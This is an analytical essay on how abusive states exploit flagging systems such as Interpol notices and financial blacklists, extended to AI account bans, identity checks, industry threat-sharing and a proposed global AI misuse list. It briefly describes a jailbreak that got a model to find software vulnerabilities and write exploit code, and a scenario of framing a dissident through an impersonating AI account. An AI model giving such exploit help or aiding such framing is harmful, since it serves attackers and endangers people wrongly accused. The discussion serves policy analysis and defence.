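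Jon's case also had a problem that no rule about notices would have fixed. An immigration judge found that he would probably face torture in El Salvador and barred his deportation there, and Interpol deleted the notice. But ICE kept him in detention because the Salvadoran warrant behind the notice still existed, and he was still detained years later.

Bromund wants Congress to forbid deportation based on an Interpol alert alone, as it has forbidden extradition on that basis. He would also place a State Department official with human rights experience in the American Interpol bureau. That official would hear from lawyers and campaign groups and could direct the bureau to protest to Interpol about an abusive alert. The bureau sometimes intervenes for American citizens, but noncitizens are most at risk.

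### Britain's rules on closing accounts

Bromund wants banks to say when they close an account because of an Interpol alert. The customer would then have a document to show to the authorities, and researchers could find out how often banks close accounts for this reason. He does not think governments should force banks to keep customers named in alerts, since many of those customers are guilty.

Britain adopted a broader version of this idea in regulations made in 2025. Banks and payment firms must give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, and must explain the decision in writing in enough detail for the customer to challenge it. The rules apply only to contracts made from 28 April 2026, so they do not help people who opened accounts earlier. They also do not cover refusals to open an account, the most common problem among the exiles whom Polak and Yildiz surveyed.

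A bank does not have to meet these requirements if it suspects serious crime. Some exception is necessary, because three months' warning would give a real money launderer time to empty the account. But a dissident on Russia's list appears in a compliance database as linked to terrorism, one of the most serious crimes. The bank could therefore use the false flag as its reason for not telling the customer about it.

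How often this happens will depend on what banks count as suspicion. A regulator could tell them that a foreign government's listing is not enough by itself, much as American law treats a red notice. Banks would then need another sign of crime to stay silent. They might still close the account, since the rules do not change their incentive to be cautious, but the customer would at least know what to contest.

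### Naming the abusers

When a receiver refuses to act, the accusing state loses little and can try again in another country. Congress wanted TRAP to penalize states that abuse the system. The Helsinki Commission (2021), a US government body whose leaders backed the provision, presented naming abusers as one of the provision's purposes. The law requires the Justice and State departments to list countries that repeatedly misuse red notices and diffusions for political ends. The departments must also ask Interpol to censure those countries and restrict their access to its data, and press it to publish how many requests it receives from each member and how many it refuses.

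By late 2023 the U.S. Departments of Justice and State had published three reports, none of which named a country, according to Bromund. The second, *Biannual Assessment of INTERPOL Member Country Abuse of INTERPOL Red Notices*, stated that misuse "seems to have receded" since Interpol's reforms of 2016 and 2017. Bromund calls this claim groundless. It could be true, but the report's main text gives no numbers to support it. Officials may have named countries in an annex restricted to law enforcement, but a secret list would put little public pressure on those countries.

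A joint committee of the British parliament was blunter, naming China, Russia and Turkey in July 2025 as the most prolific abusers, according to Davies in *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression*. A parliamentary committee can say this more easily than a justice department, which may soon need help from those countries' police.

The American departments had to report for about four years, under a requirement due to end around mid-2026. Interpol has still not published the figures for each country.

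### Suspending a state from Interpol

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Britain tried to have Russia suspended from Interpol, with support from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Interpol's Executive Committee refused, and Interpol placed Russia under closer checks instead.

Interpol's constitution sets out how a country joins but has no article on expelling one. Bromund thinks the General Assembly might in theory be able to vote a member out. Governments that only want to stop an abusive state's alerts don't need a new power, because Interpol's corrective measures already include suspending a bureau's right to send requests.

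Bromund argues that suspending a country from Interpol would serve less to punish it than to show others that continued abuse has consequences. At present a state risks little by sending a bad request, so it can send many. Lemon reports that after the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey tried to issue 60,000 red notices, more than four times as many as Interpol issued worldwide that year. The attempt failed, but Turkey remained a member with the right to send more.

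One argument against suspension is that it would let some ordinary criminals escape. For example, murderers flee both into and out of Russia, and fewer would be caught if Russian police could neither send nor receive alerts. Another is that a suspended government would keep its domestic warrants and could still pursue exiles through friendly neighbours or regional bodies such as the Arab Interior Ministers' Council, where it may face weaker checks.

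Suspensions also have no obvious stopping point. If Russia's overturned flags justify suspension, Turkey and Tajikistan could be next, and no published threshold separates states that abuse flags from those whose police are merely careless. Lemon points out that suspending abusers would mean giving up the assumption that all members meet the same standard of justice. That assumption is false, but it helps persuade very different governments to share information.

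Suspending only a country's outgoing alerts seems the best compromise. If Russia were suspended this way, its police would still learn about foreign fugitives on their territory, but it would have to pursue its own suspects country by country. Some real criminals would have more time to evade arrest, so the penalty should depend on a published test, such as the share of a country's alerts that fail a random audit. The test should apply to democracies as well.

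Democracies could also leave Interpol and form their own police organisation. Lemon mentions this as the most drastic option, and Bromund sees no sign that any democracy wants to do the work. A fugitive could avoid the new organisation's notices by moving to a country outside it.

### The suspension of Colombia

The Egmont Group of FIUs has shown that a network of this kind can suspend a member. In a public speech in 2024, Colombia's president revealed information that another country's FIU had shared in confidence. The information was about the purchase of Pegasus spyware by Colombian police intelligence under the previous government. According to Reimer, the group suspended Colombia from its secure network, and such suspensions are rare.

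The breach was unusually easy to punish because the president committed it in public and it threatened every other member, since intelligence they had shared could be disclosed in the same way. When a government uses bank data to jail a dissident, as Belarus did with Ales Bialiatski, the other FIUs lose nothing directly, and the government can say it used the data for the tax case it was investigating. Colombia's suspension is therefore poor evidence that Egmont would punish repression, and Reimer gives no example of Egmont doing so.

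Egmont's procedures could apply to such a case. Another member can ask the secretariat to open a compliance review, and one can start automatically if FATF's evaluators rate an FIU poorly on independence or confidentiality. A member that does not fix the problem can lose its access to the network or its membership. Reimer suggests that campaigners work through sympathetic FIUs or observers such as the World Bank. He also wants Egmont to write a protocol to help FIUs recognise politically motivated requests before answering them.

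Individual countries can act without a vote, as Poland and Lithuania did when they suspended their legal assistance treaties with Belarus. The suspensions came too late to help Bialiatski, but they closed a channel that the Belarusian government had abused.

FATF also suspended Russia in February 2023, for invading Ukraine, not for listing dissidents. Rosfinmonitoring has since added people to its list faster than before. Because the suspension was never meant to stop the listings, the increase is little evidence about deterrence. It does show that a suspended member can still produce flags that foreign banks read.

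### Recommendation 8 and unintended consequences

FATF's strongest tool is the grey list, which it uses to punish governments for doing too little about illicit money. It has tried hardest to restrain governments that go too far through Recommendation 8, its standard on non-profit organisations. Under the November 2023 revision, countries should identify which non-profits terrorist financiers could realistically exploit, apply focused and proportionate measures to those, and avoid unduly disrupting legitimate non-profit work.

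Governments often claim that FATF requires their restrictive laws. Since the revision, campaigners can answer that such laws break the standard. Reimer suggests similar arguments based on other recommendations, for example that a ministry violates the FIU's independence when it uses the FIU to collect activists' bank details. Evaluators can act on these arguments, but they cannot repeal the laws.

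FATF also has a procedure for dealing with the unintended consequences of its standards. Reimer explains that it can examine harm in a grey-listed country, but that campaigners need support from members of FATF or its regional bodies, the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund to start it. A repressive government can avoid the procedure by staying off the grey list.

### Laws that changed under pressure

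Reimer describes several countries where governments used FATF's aims to justify restrictions on non-profits and then met resistance. In Zimbabwe, appeals to the World Bank helped delay a bill on "private voluntary organisations", which expired when the parliament's term ended. The government later introduced a new version, and President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed it in April 2025.

Kyrgyzstan passed a "foreign agents" law in 2024, after the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe helped remove most of its harshest provisions. By November 2025, only a handful of groups had registered and the justice ministry had inspected none of them. This is a better result than Zimbabwe's, but the government can still enforce the law against a particular group whenever it chooses.

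Courts achieved more in two other cases. Slovakia's constitutional court struck down legislation on non-profits that the government had defended as fulfilling FATF's recommendations. In Republika Srpska, a self-governing part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, non-profits complained to FATF's regional partner in October 2023 that a proposed law went beyond FATF's standards. The authorities adopted a law anyway in February 2025, and Bosnia's constitutional court suspended it.

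Banks resisted a Hungarian bill of May 2025 that would have made them watch for foreign donations to civil society groups and apply to the groups' senior staff the checks normally reserved for politicians. The bankers' association said it was "impossible to comply", mainly because of the cost, and the governing party postponed the vote the next month. Reimer concludes that campaigners should look for allies who have financial reasons to object, even if they care little about civil liberties.

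A government can also change its method. After five attempts to pass a foreign agents law in Bulgaria failed, Russia-aligned members of parliament set up a commission to investigate funding from George and Alexander Soros. The commission stopped work after the April 2026 election.

These cases all concern domestic laws. They show that outside pressure can delay or soften repression at home, especially when courts or banks join in, but none shows a state that stopped flagging exiles.

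### Who pays and who votes

Interpol's 77 free member countries provide 66 percent of its revenue but have only 39 percent of the votes in its General Assembly. If all 196 members voted, the free countries would need 22 others to reach a simple majority. Bromund expects most governments that are not fully free to oppose any expulsion because they fear being expelled next.

Those governments do not always vote together. In 2018 the same one-country-one-vote Assembly elected a South Korean police official as president over the Russian candidate, after a campaign against the Russian. But governments are much more willing to vote against a candidate than to create a penalty that could later be applied to their own country.

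The Executive Committee matters more for suspensions because it approves the long ones. Democracies lost their majority on it in 2021, and after the 2024 elections they held at best seven of its 13 seats. Bromund wants democracies to form a caucus that agrees on candidates, and to wait for a secure majority before trying again to suspend any state.

Democracies could also threaten to withhold their contributions, but large gifts such as the UAE's 54 million dollars in 2017 weaken that threat. An organisation with such a donor depends less on democracies' money and has more to lose if it punishes the donor. Nobody has shown that the gift protected the UAE from a penalty. Bromund proposes a substantial rise in dues and a ban on all other funding, which would remove the conflict of interest without anyone having to prove that it had influenced a decision.

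Courts could put pressure on Interpol, as European judges did on the Security Council in the Kadi case, but Interpol's members have made this harder. According to Davies, Interpol's General Assembly adopted an agreement in November 2025 that gives the organisation broad immunity from claims in national courts.

Bromund advises democracies to put at least as much effort into their own laws as into reforming Interpol. National authorities cause most of the harm from abusive alerts, and a parliament can restrain them without needing Russia or the UAE to agree.

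## Flags and exclusions in AI access today

AI companies also exclude people, usually without any government asking them to. They close the accounts of users who break their rules, require proof of identity before unlocking some dangerous capabilities, and exchange information about threats. In June 2026, the US government briefly barred all foreigners from two AI models. In an ordinary ban, one company does all three jobs in a flagging system: it makes the accusation, records it and acts on it. A user banned by mistake therefore loses access to that company's products but can still use its competitors' products, unless the accusation reaches those companies too.

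### Account bans

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. It reported banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the following six months (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
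| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the nearly eightfold rise in bans. More users, better detection and waves of automatically created accounts could each explain part of it.

The 10.6 percent figure covers only bans that someone appealed, about one in 29, so it may not match the share of all bans that are mistaken. If those bans were typical, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. If its reviewers judged every appeal correctly and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, the number would be 42,000. The true number is probably in between. A spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so mistakes are likely to be more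 common among appealed bans than among the rest. But some people with a good case will move to a competitor instead of appealing, and some of the appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

Like refusals at Interpol, the reversal rate could have risen either because the company made more mistakes or because its reviewers caught more of them.

The totals also combine bans made for very different reasons. Anthropic tells banned users that it closes accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms of service and for signing up from a country where it does not offer Claude. Living in an unsupported country is not evidence of misuse, and the rule applies equally to dissidents and officials there. If another company received a list of banned accounts without the reasons for the bans, it could not tell people banned for their location from criminals.

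The same Anthropic team, Safeguards, designs the detection systems behind the bans and reviews the appeals. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and members of an organisation whose access Anthropic has paused can ask for a review. The support page says replies are slower than normal, but it sets no deadline and does not offer to show users the evidence against them. Users do find out that they are banned, which Interpol does not guarantee for people flagged through its systems, but they have to answer an accusation they may not have seen in full.

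Users in the EU can appeal some social media suspensions to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes over Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It does not cover any AI assistants. But some features of Claude fall under the act, and Anthropic publishes reports on how it handles complaints about them. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, which the act requires, has a section on how users can seek redress. European law may therefore already provide a basis for outside review of some AI bans, though not all.

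OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes counts of things such as government requests for data and child-safety reports on its *Trust & transparency* page, but these are not comparable with Anthropic's ban totals. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI mistakenly suspended many accounts at once, and it later rolled out a fix. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's forum, a user hoped that the fix would cover their account. A support representative replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had already reviewed it by hand. Someone banned alone has to persuade a reviewer without the thousands of simultaneous complaints that would quickly alert a company to a fault.

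### Identity checks

A request to an AI model can look the same whether the user is defending a computer system or attacking it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing software or from a thief. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme that relaxes some safeguards for people who can show who they are and why they need the help.

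The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue, which makes certain models less likely to refuse defensive work such as malware analysis. Red is for approved organisations, with rare exceptions. It adds specialised cybersecurity models for work such as testing a client's defences by trying to break in. OpenAI says it relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red users, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets the standard version.

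According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants for individual access have to pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, which the identity-checking company Persona carries out. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the verified person is logging in, so a stolen password is not enough to take over a trusted account. OpenAI originally gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to set one up, and later moved the deadline to 1 October.

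OpenAI judges each application on the person's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". These criteria leave the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants can resubmit their documents, but there is no appeal to anyone else.

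A security researcher described such a refusal on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Persona had accepted the researcher's documents, but OpenAI told the researcher that it could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Four or five more attempts failed in the same way. A colleague on the same team got in after several tries, and Anthropic had approved the researcher for its own programme immediately. The researcher suspected a bug because they had earlier applied through the form for organisations by mistake. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. The two companies decide separately, so the refusal did not affect the researcher's access at Anthropic.

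OpenAI has a reason to keep its checks secret, since a detailed explanation of a refusal would help an attacker pass next time. A refusal also does much less harm than a ban, because the person can still use ordinary ChatGPT. But the company does make mistakes. After correcting a fault in its verification process, it removed access from some Blue accounts, apologised and told the holders to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

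Identity checks also depend on government-issued documents. Exiles sometimes cannot renew their passports, and Turkey cancelled Enes Kanter Freedom's while he was travelling. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers a separate check for software developers, lists expired documents and documents not issued by a government among the common reasons for failure. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak does not say whether its know-your-customer check compares applicants with sanctions lists or compliance databases, as banks do. If it does, an entry on Russia's or Turkey's list might count against an applicant.

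Anthropic introduced an identity check for a different purpose. From 8 July 2026, its privacy policy allowed it to ask some users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the check applies to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Persona runs these checks too.

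The check may save some people from a ban, for example by proving they are adults. But a user who has stayed anonymous for safety must give up that anonymity to contest the flag. Asylum seekers run a similar risk when they complain to Interpol. The danger is smaller for Anthropic's users because the company does not send their documents to their home government as part of the appeal, though a leak or a legal demand could still expose the documents.

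An identity check can also make a ban last longer. Someone who loses an anonymous account can often open another with a new email address, but this is harder if the company has a record of their face and passport.

### What the companies tell one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about the most serious risks from advanced AI. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.

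The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members may share "information about potential threat actors". The Forum does not say whether this means, for example, a description of a hacking group's methods or the email addresses and payment details from particular accounts. Its examples of information already exchanged are security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), none of which has to identify a user.

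The rules on use also leave it unclear whether members share personal data. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) permits members to use what they receive for "threat actor profiling", solely for safety and security, and this could involve individuals or anonymous groups. But nothing in the Forum's publications describes a common register of banned users or obliges one member to ban someone because another did, so it would be wrong to call the agreement a shared blacklist.

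The agreement protects the companies' intellectual property and keeps their exchanges within competition law. The May paper mentions no procedure for telling people that a member has shared information about them, or for correcting that information. Notifying a real hacking group would defeat the purpose of sharing the information, but an independent auditor could check the shared records for errors without alerting anyone.

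The Forum wants to bring in more participants, starting with leading AI companies outside its membership, and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Each new participant would increase the consequences of a mistake, particularly if the shared material includes account details.

Companies have also begun to use the arrangement to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Copying can be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But it also threatens the companies' revenue, so they have an incentive to interpret "threat" broadly. Account details would be very useful for catching a copier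 who moves between services, though Bloomberg's sources do not say that the companies exchange them.

Anthropic also shares information beyond the Forum. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, and some had used Claude for systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Sharing can protect exiles, because a spyware vendor that one company expels will probably try another.

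AI companies already routinely report user uploads to one central body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI sent 126,597. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Anyone with access to the file can check such a match. An accusation that a user was preparing a cyberattack is much harder to verify, because it often depends on what the user intended and whether the target's owner had given permission.

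### The order against foreign users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those who worked for Anthropic.

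Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to restrict access to two models by nationality, effective immediately. The letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter sent to the department by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. It advises companies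 that use such models to work out which staff are foreign nationals and whether they can reach a restricted model, even indirectly through other software.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with the report and the older models to test. If the claim is right, the order did little to keep the technique from attackers.

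Masnick (2026) objects in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that the government acted with "zero due process". He also recalls the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of its models. That dispute gives some reason to suspect a political motive but does not prove one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so it is unlikely to have acted out of a wish to hurt the company.

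The order excluded users by nationality without accusing any of them of wrongdoing, so it shut out a Russian exile in Berlin on the same ground as the Russian officials pursuing that exile. Anthropic then excluded Americans as well, which the order did not require, because it could not quickly separate permitted users from forbidden ones and serving the wrong person could have broken the law. Banks drop customers over doubtful alerts for much the same reason. If Anthropic had held proof of every user's nationality, it could have excluded only foreigners.

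Individual users had no evident way to contest the order. Anthropic negotiated for them, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks as intense and daily. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had considered "diversion risks", presumably the risk that the model would reach people outside the approved group. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners whom the government had approved. For a few days, access to both companies' newest models depended on the government's approval of each customer.

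The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 initially returned only for the approved American organisations.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and "misuse patterns", and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Anthropic can describe a pattern without naming a user, but the commitment does not specify whether it will do so.

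Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A published scale would give governments a threshold for acting, which Interpol still lacks for its measures against member states. It would also let governments judge a technique without accusing a particular user.

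### Bills before Congress

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process set out in law. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of advanced AI, would create one. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

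A summary by PRIA, a legislative analysis service, says the bill would require large developers to register, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These duties concern companies and models, and the summary mentions no list of dangerous users. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes another House bill from June, which would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Secretary. An incident report might well identify a user, depending on how officials write the rules.

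According to press reports summarized in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Trump administration has been discussing voluntary standards for new models with AI companies and considering an independent regulator to vet the models. It had published no draft by the end of July. These plans, too, were about which models companies may release. No government appears to have publicly proposed an international list of AI misusers.

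The GUARD Act would affect individual users more directly. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* explains that the bill would require people to prove their age before using almost any AI chatbot, possibly by uploading government ID. Ticking a box or typing in a date of birth would not be enough. The bill is meant to check ages and would not specify whom companies should refuse for misuse. But if companies complied by collecting identity documents, they could link far more accounts to real names, which they would need to do to enforce a common list.

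## The argument that a global AI misuse list would be captured

A global AI misuse list would be a shared record, kept by governments and AI companies, of people who misuse AI. Any member could submit a name, a central hub would store it, and AI providers everywhere would cut the person off or withhold their models' most dangerous capabilities. The idea is attractive because someone banned by one company for seeking help with a pathogen can open an account with a competitor.

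The argument that repressive governments would capture the list has four premises:

1. Shutting an opponent out of AI is worth something to a repressive government.
2. A global list has to accept names from repressive governments.
3. The hub cannot tell a false accusation from a true one.
4. Providers will restrict the people on the list without checking, and often more than the rules require.

The argument also assumes that the list's rules forbid political entries. Without such a rule, listing a dissident would not count as capture, though it would harm the dissident just as much.

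### What an exile would lose

Losing an AI account is much milder than being arrested at an airport, and the person can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. In autumn 2026, people were using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex to reverse-engineer the software in devices they owned, such as smart televisions. After the companies began blocking requests and restricting accounts, some of these users said they were moving to models that nobody could take away from them (Koebler 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*).

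Koebler thinks this will put the practice out of reach of most people. A large model needs expensive hardware, and anyone who rents it from a hosting company again has an account that the list could cover. A ban could also cut off the AI tools described in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), which connect to a user's email, workplace messages and browser. An exiled programmer or translator whose competitors all use the strongest models would probably feel the loss within weeks.

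The accusation might do more harm than the ban. Compliance databases copy official lists, and a bank or an employer would want to know if someone had used AI for a cyberattack. More than half of the exiles in the survey of Turkey's asset freezes reported this kind of trouble with banks or payment companies.

China already devotes a lot of effort to getting critics' accounts closed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. The reports claimed that 300 operators were at work in one province and that the operations covered more than 300 foreign platforms. Their methods included false complaints meant to get dissidents' social media accounts taken down. A government may care less about closing a dissident's AI account, because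 it doesn't give the dissident an audience. But submitting a name to the list would take almost no effort, so even a small benefit could make it worthwhile.

### Who could submit names

AI companies could run the list themselves, or a group of democracies could run it and exclude repressive governments. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body. But setting standards is very different from listing users.

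Such a list would not be global, but it would still obstruct many misusers if it covered the companies with the strongest models. It would do least to stop those backed by a state. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines.

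A more serious problem is that the remaining members could abuse the list too. Japan, a democracy, pursued Paul Watson through Interpol for more than a decade. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from two AI models without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Prokopenko warns that Western governments may eventually copy Russia's use of financial blacklists against its opponents.

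The United States may also widen the exchange of information about AI users. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI to count as "critical infrastructure", which would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the change because almost every other critical sector now uses AI. Both could be right, since officials can use a channel for purposes its supporters never intended.

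Even a list that accepted names from every government would not have to publish them all. The Security Council adds people to its sanctions list only if its members agree, which seems to have kept off people whom only one government feared. But that rule also let China block the listing of Masood Azhar for years.

Some of the governments submitting names to a global list would also employ people who belonged on it. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September report on misuse of Claude, in which state-linked organisations and their contractors used the model for surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents abroad. If a hub listed a government's contractors, that government would probably retaliate by submitting names in return.

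### What usage records can prove

AI providers have a record of what the accused person did, which Interpol has never had. Abdalla notes that they may keep account details, prompts, conversation histories and their own conclusions about the user. If a hub refused every name that a provider's records did not support, a government could not get a critic listed merely by calling him a hacker. Of all the differences between an AI list and the older systems, the existence of these records most weakens the argument that the list would be captured.

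But records help only when the conduct took place on a participating provider's service. If a government accuses an exile of writing malware with an open-weight model on a home computer, no company can confirm or refute the accusation. The hub would have only the government's account, as Interpol does.

Providers also misread their own records. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse", two days after the researcher published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. According to Koebler, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called such blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". If providers had shared a list, all the others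 could have received the accusation during those 11 days, and each would then have needed the correction.

Some dissidents do work that is easy to mistake for misuse. A programmer who builds a tool to get around internet censorship has to study how to evade network controls, and a technician who checks exiles' phones for spyware has to take malware apart. The programmer may be breaking the law at home, so a prosecutor there could submit an accurate account of the work and call it misuse.

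A chat also leaves out most of a person's circumstances. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian news site The Logic reported that she had shared concerning messages with ChatGPT the previous June. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that the police knew about her mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chat. The missing context made her look less dangerous than she was, but it could equally make a novelist or a researcher look like a threat.

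Checking the records would also put the accused at risk. The hub would have to read prompts that might reveal an exile's sources, contacts or whereabouts, and a leak could harm the exile more than the ban would. If providers instead checked their own records and sent the hub only a verdict, the hub would again be relying on someone else's summary.

Abdalla notes that a company's decisions about what to retain largely determine what governments can obtain from it. Researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, have sensibly urged AI companies to preserve evidence of state operations against exiles, but governments could demand those records too. Police can also ask a company who typed a particular prompt. American investigators did this to identify a ChatGPT user who had shared prompts with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers that request, made in a child safety case,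 appropriately narrow, but a repressive government could use the same technique to identify everyone who asked how to reach a banned website.

### Framing a dissident

A government could manufacture the misconduct it reports instead of inventing an accusation. The Chinese status reports describe operators doing something close to this on social media. According to the user, they posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In another operation, they apparently attached AI-made "screenshots" to false complaints as evidence.

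Operators once forged US county court documents and showed them to a social media platform, hoping it would remove content. The user quoted a Chinese security official as saying that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential.

These claims all come from one user, who may have exaggerated to impress superiors. OpenAI's investigators found public evidence that fits some of them. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and five Bluesky accounts impersonating him were created on the same day. The investigators could not confirm that anyone had sent the false complaints, or that the complaints had caused the restriction. The harassment of dissidents has continued in any case. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts, apparently supporting the Chinese government, that asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, whom the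 earlier operators had also targeted. The model refused to write personal attacks on him.

An operator could adapt these methods to AI by opening an account in an exile's name, asking for help with malware and waiting for the provider to detect it. The provider would then have genuine records of misuse, so checking them would wrongly confirm the accusation against the exile. No such case appears to be publicly known, but without a shared list there has been little reason to try it.

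Requiring a passport and a selfie would stop many impostors, but a government could get around this by issuing a real passport in the exile's name with an agent's photograph. Still, framing someone this way takes much more work than sending Interpol a false fraud charge, so a government would be more likely to do it to a few prominent critics than to thousands of people.

### What governments already ask for

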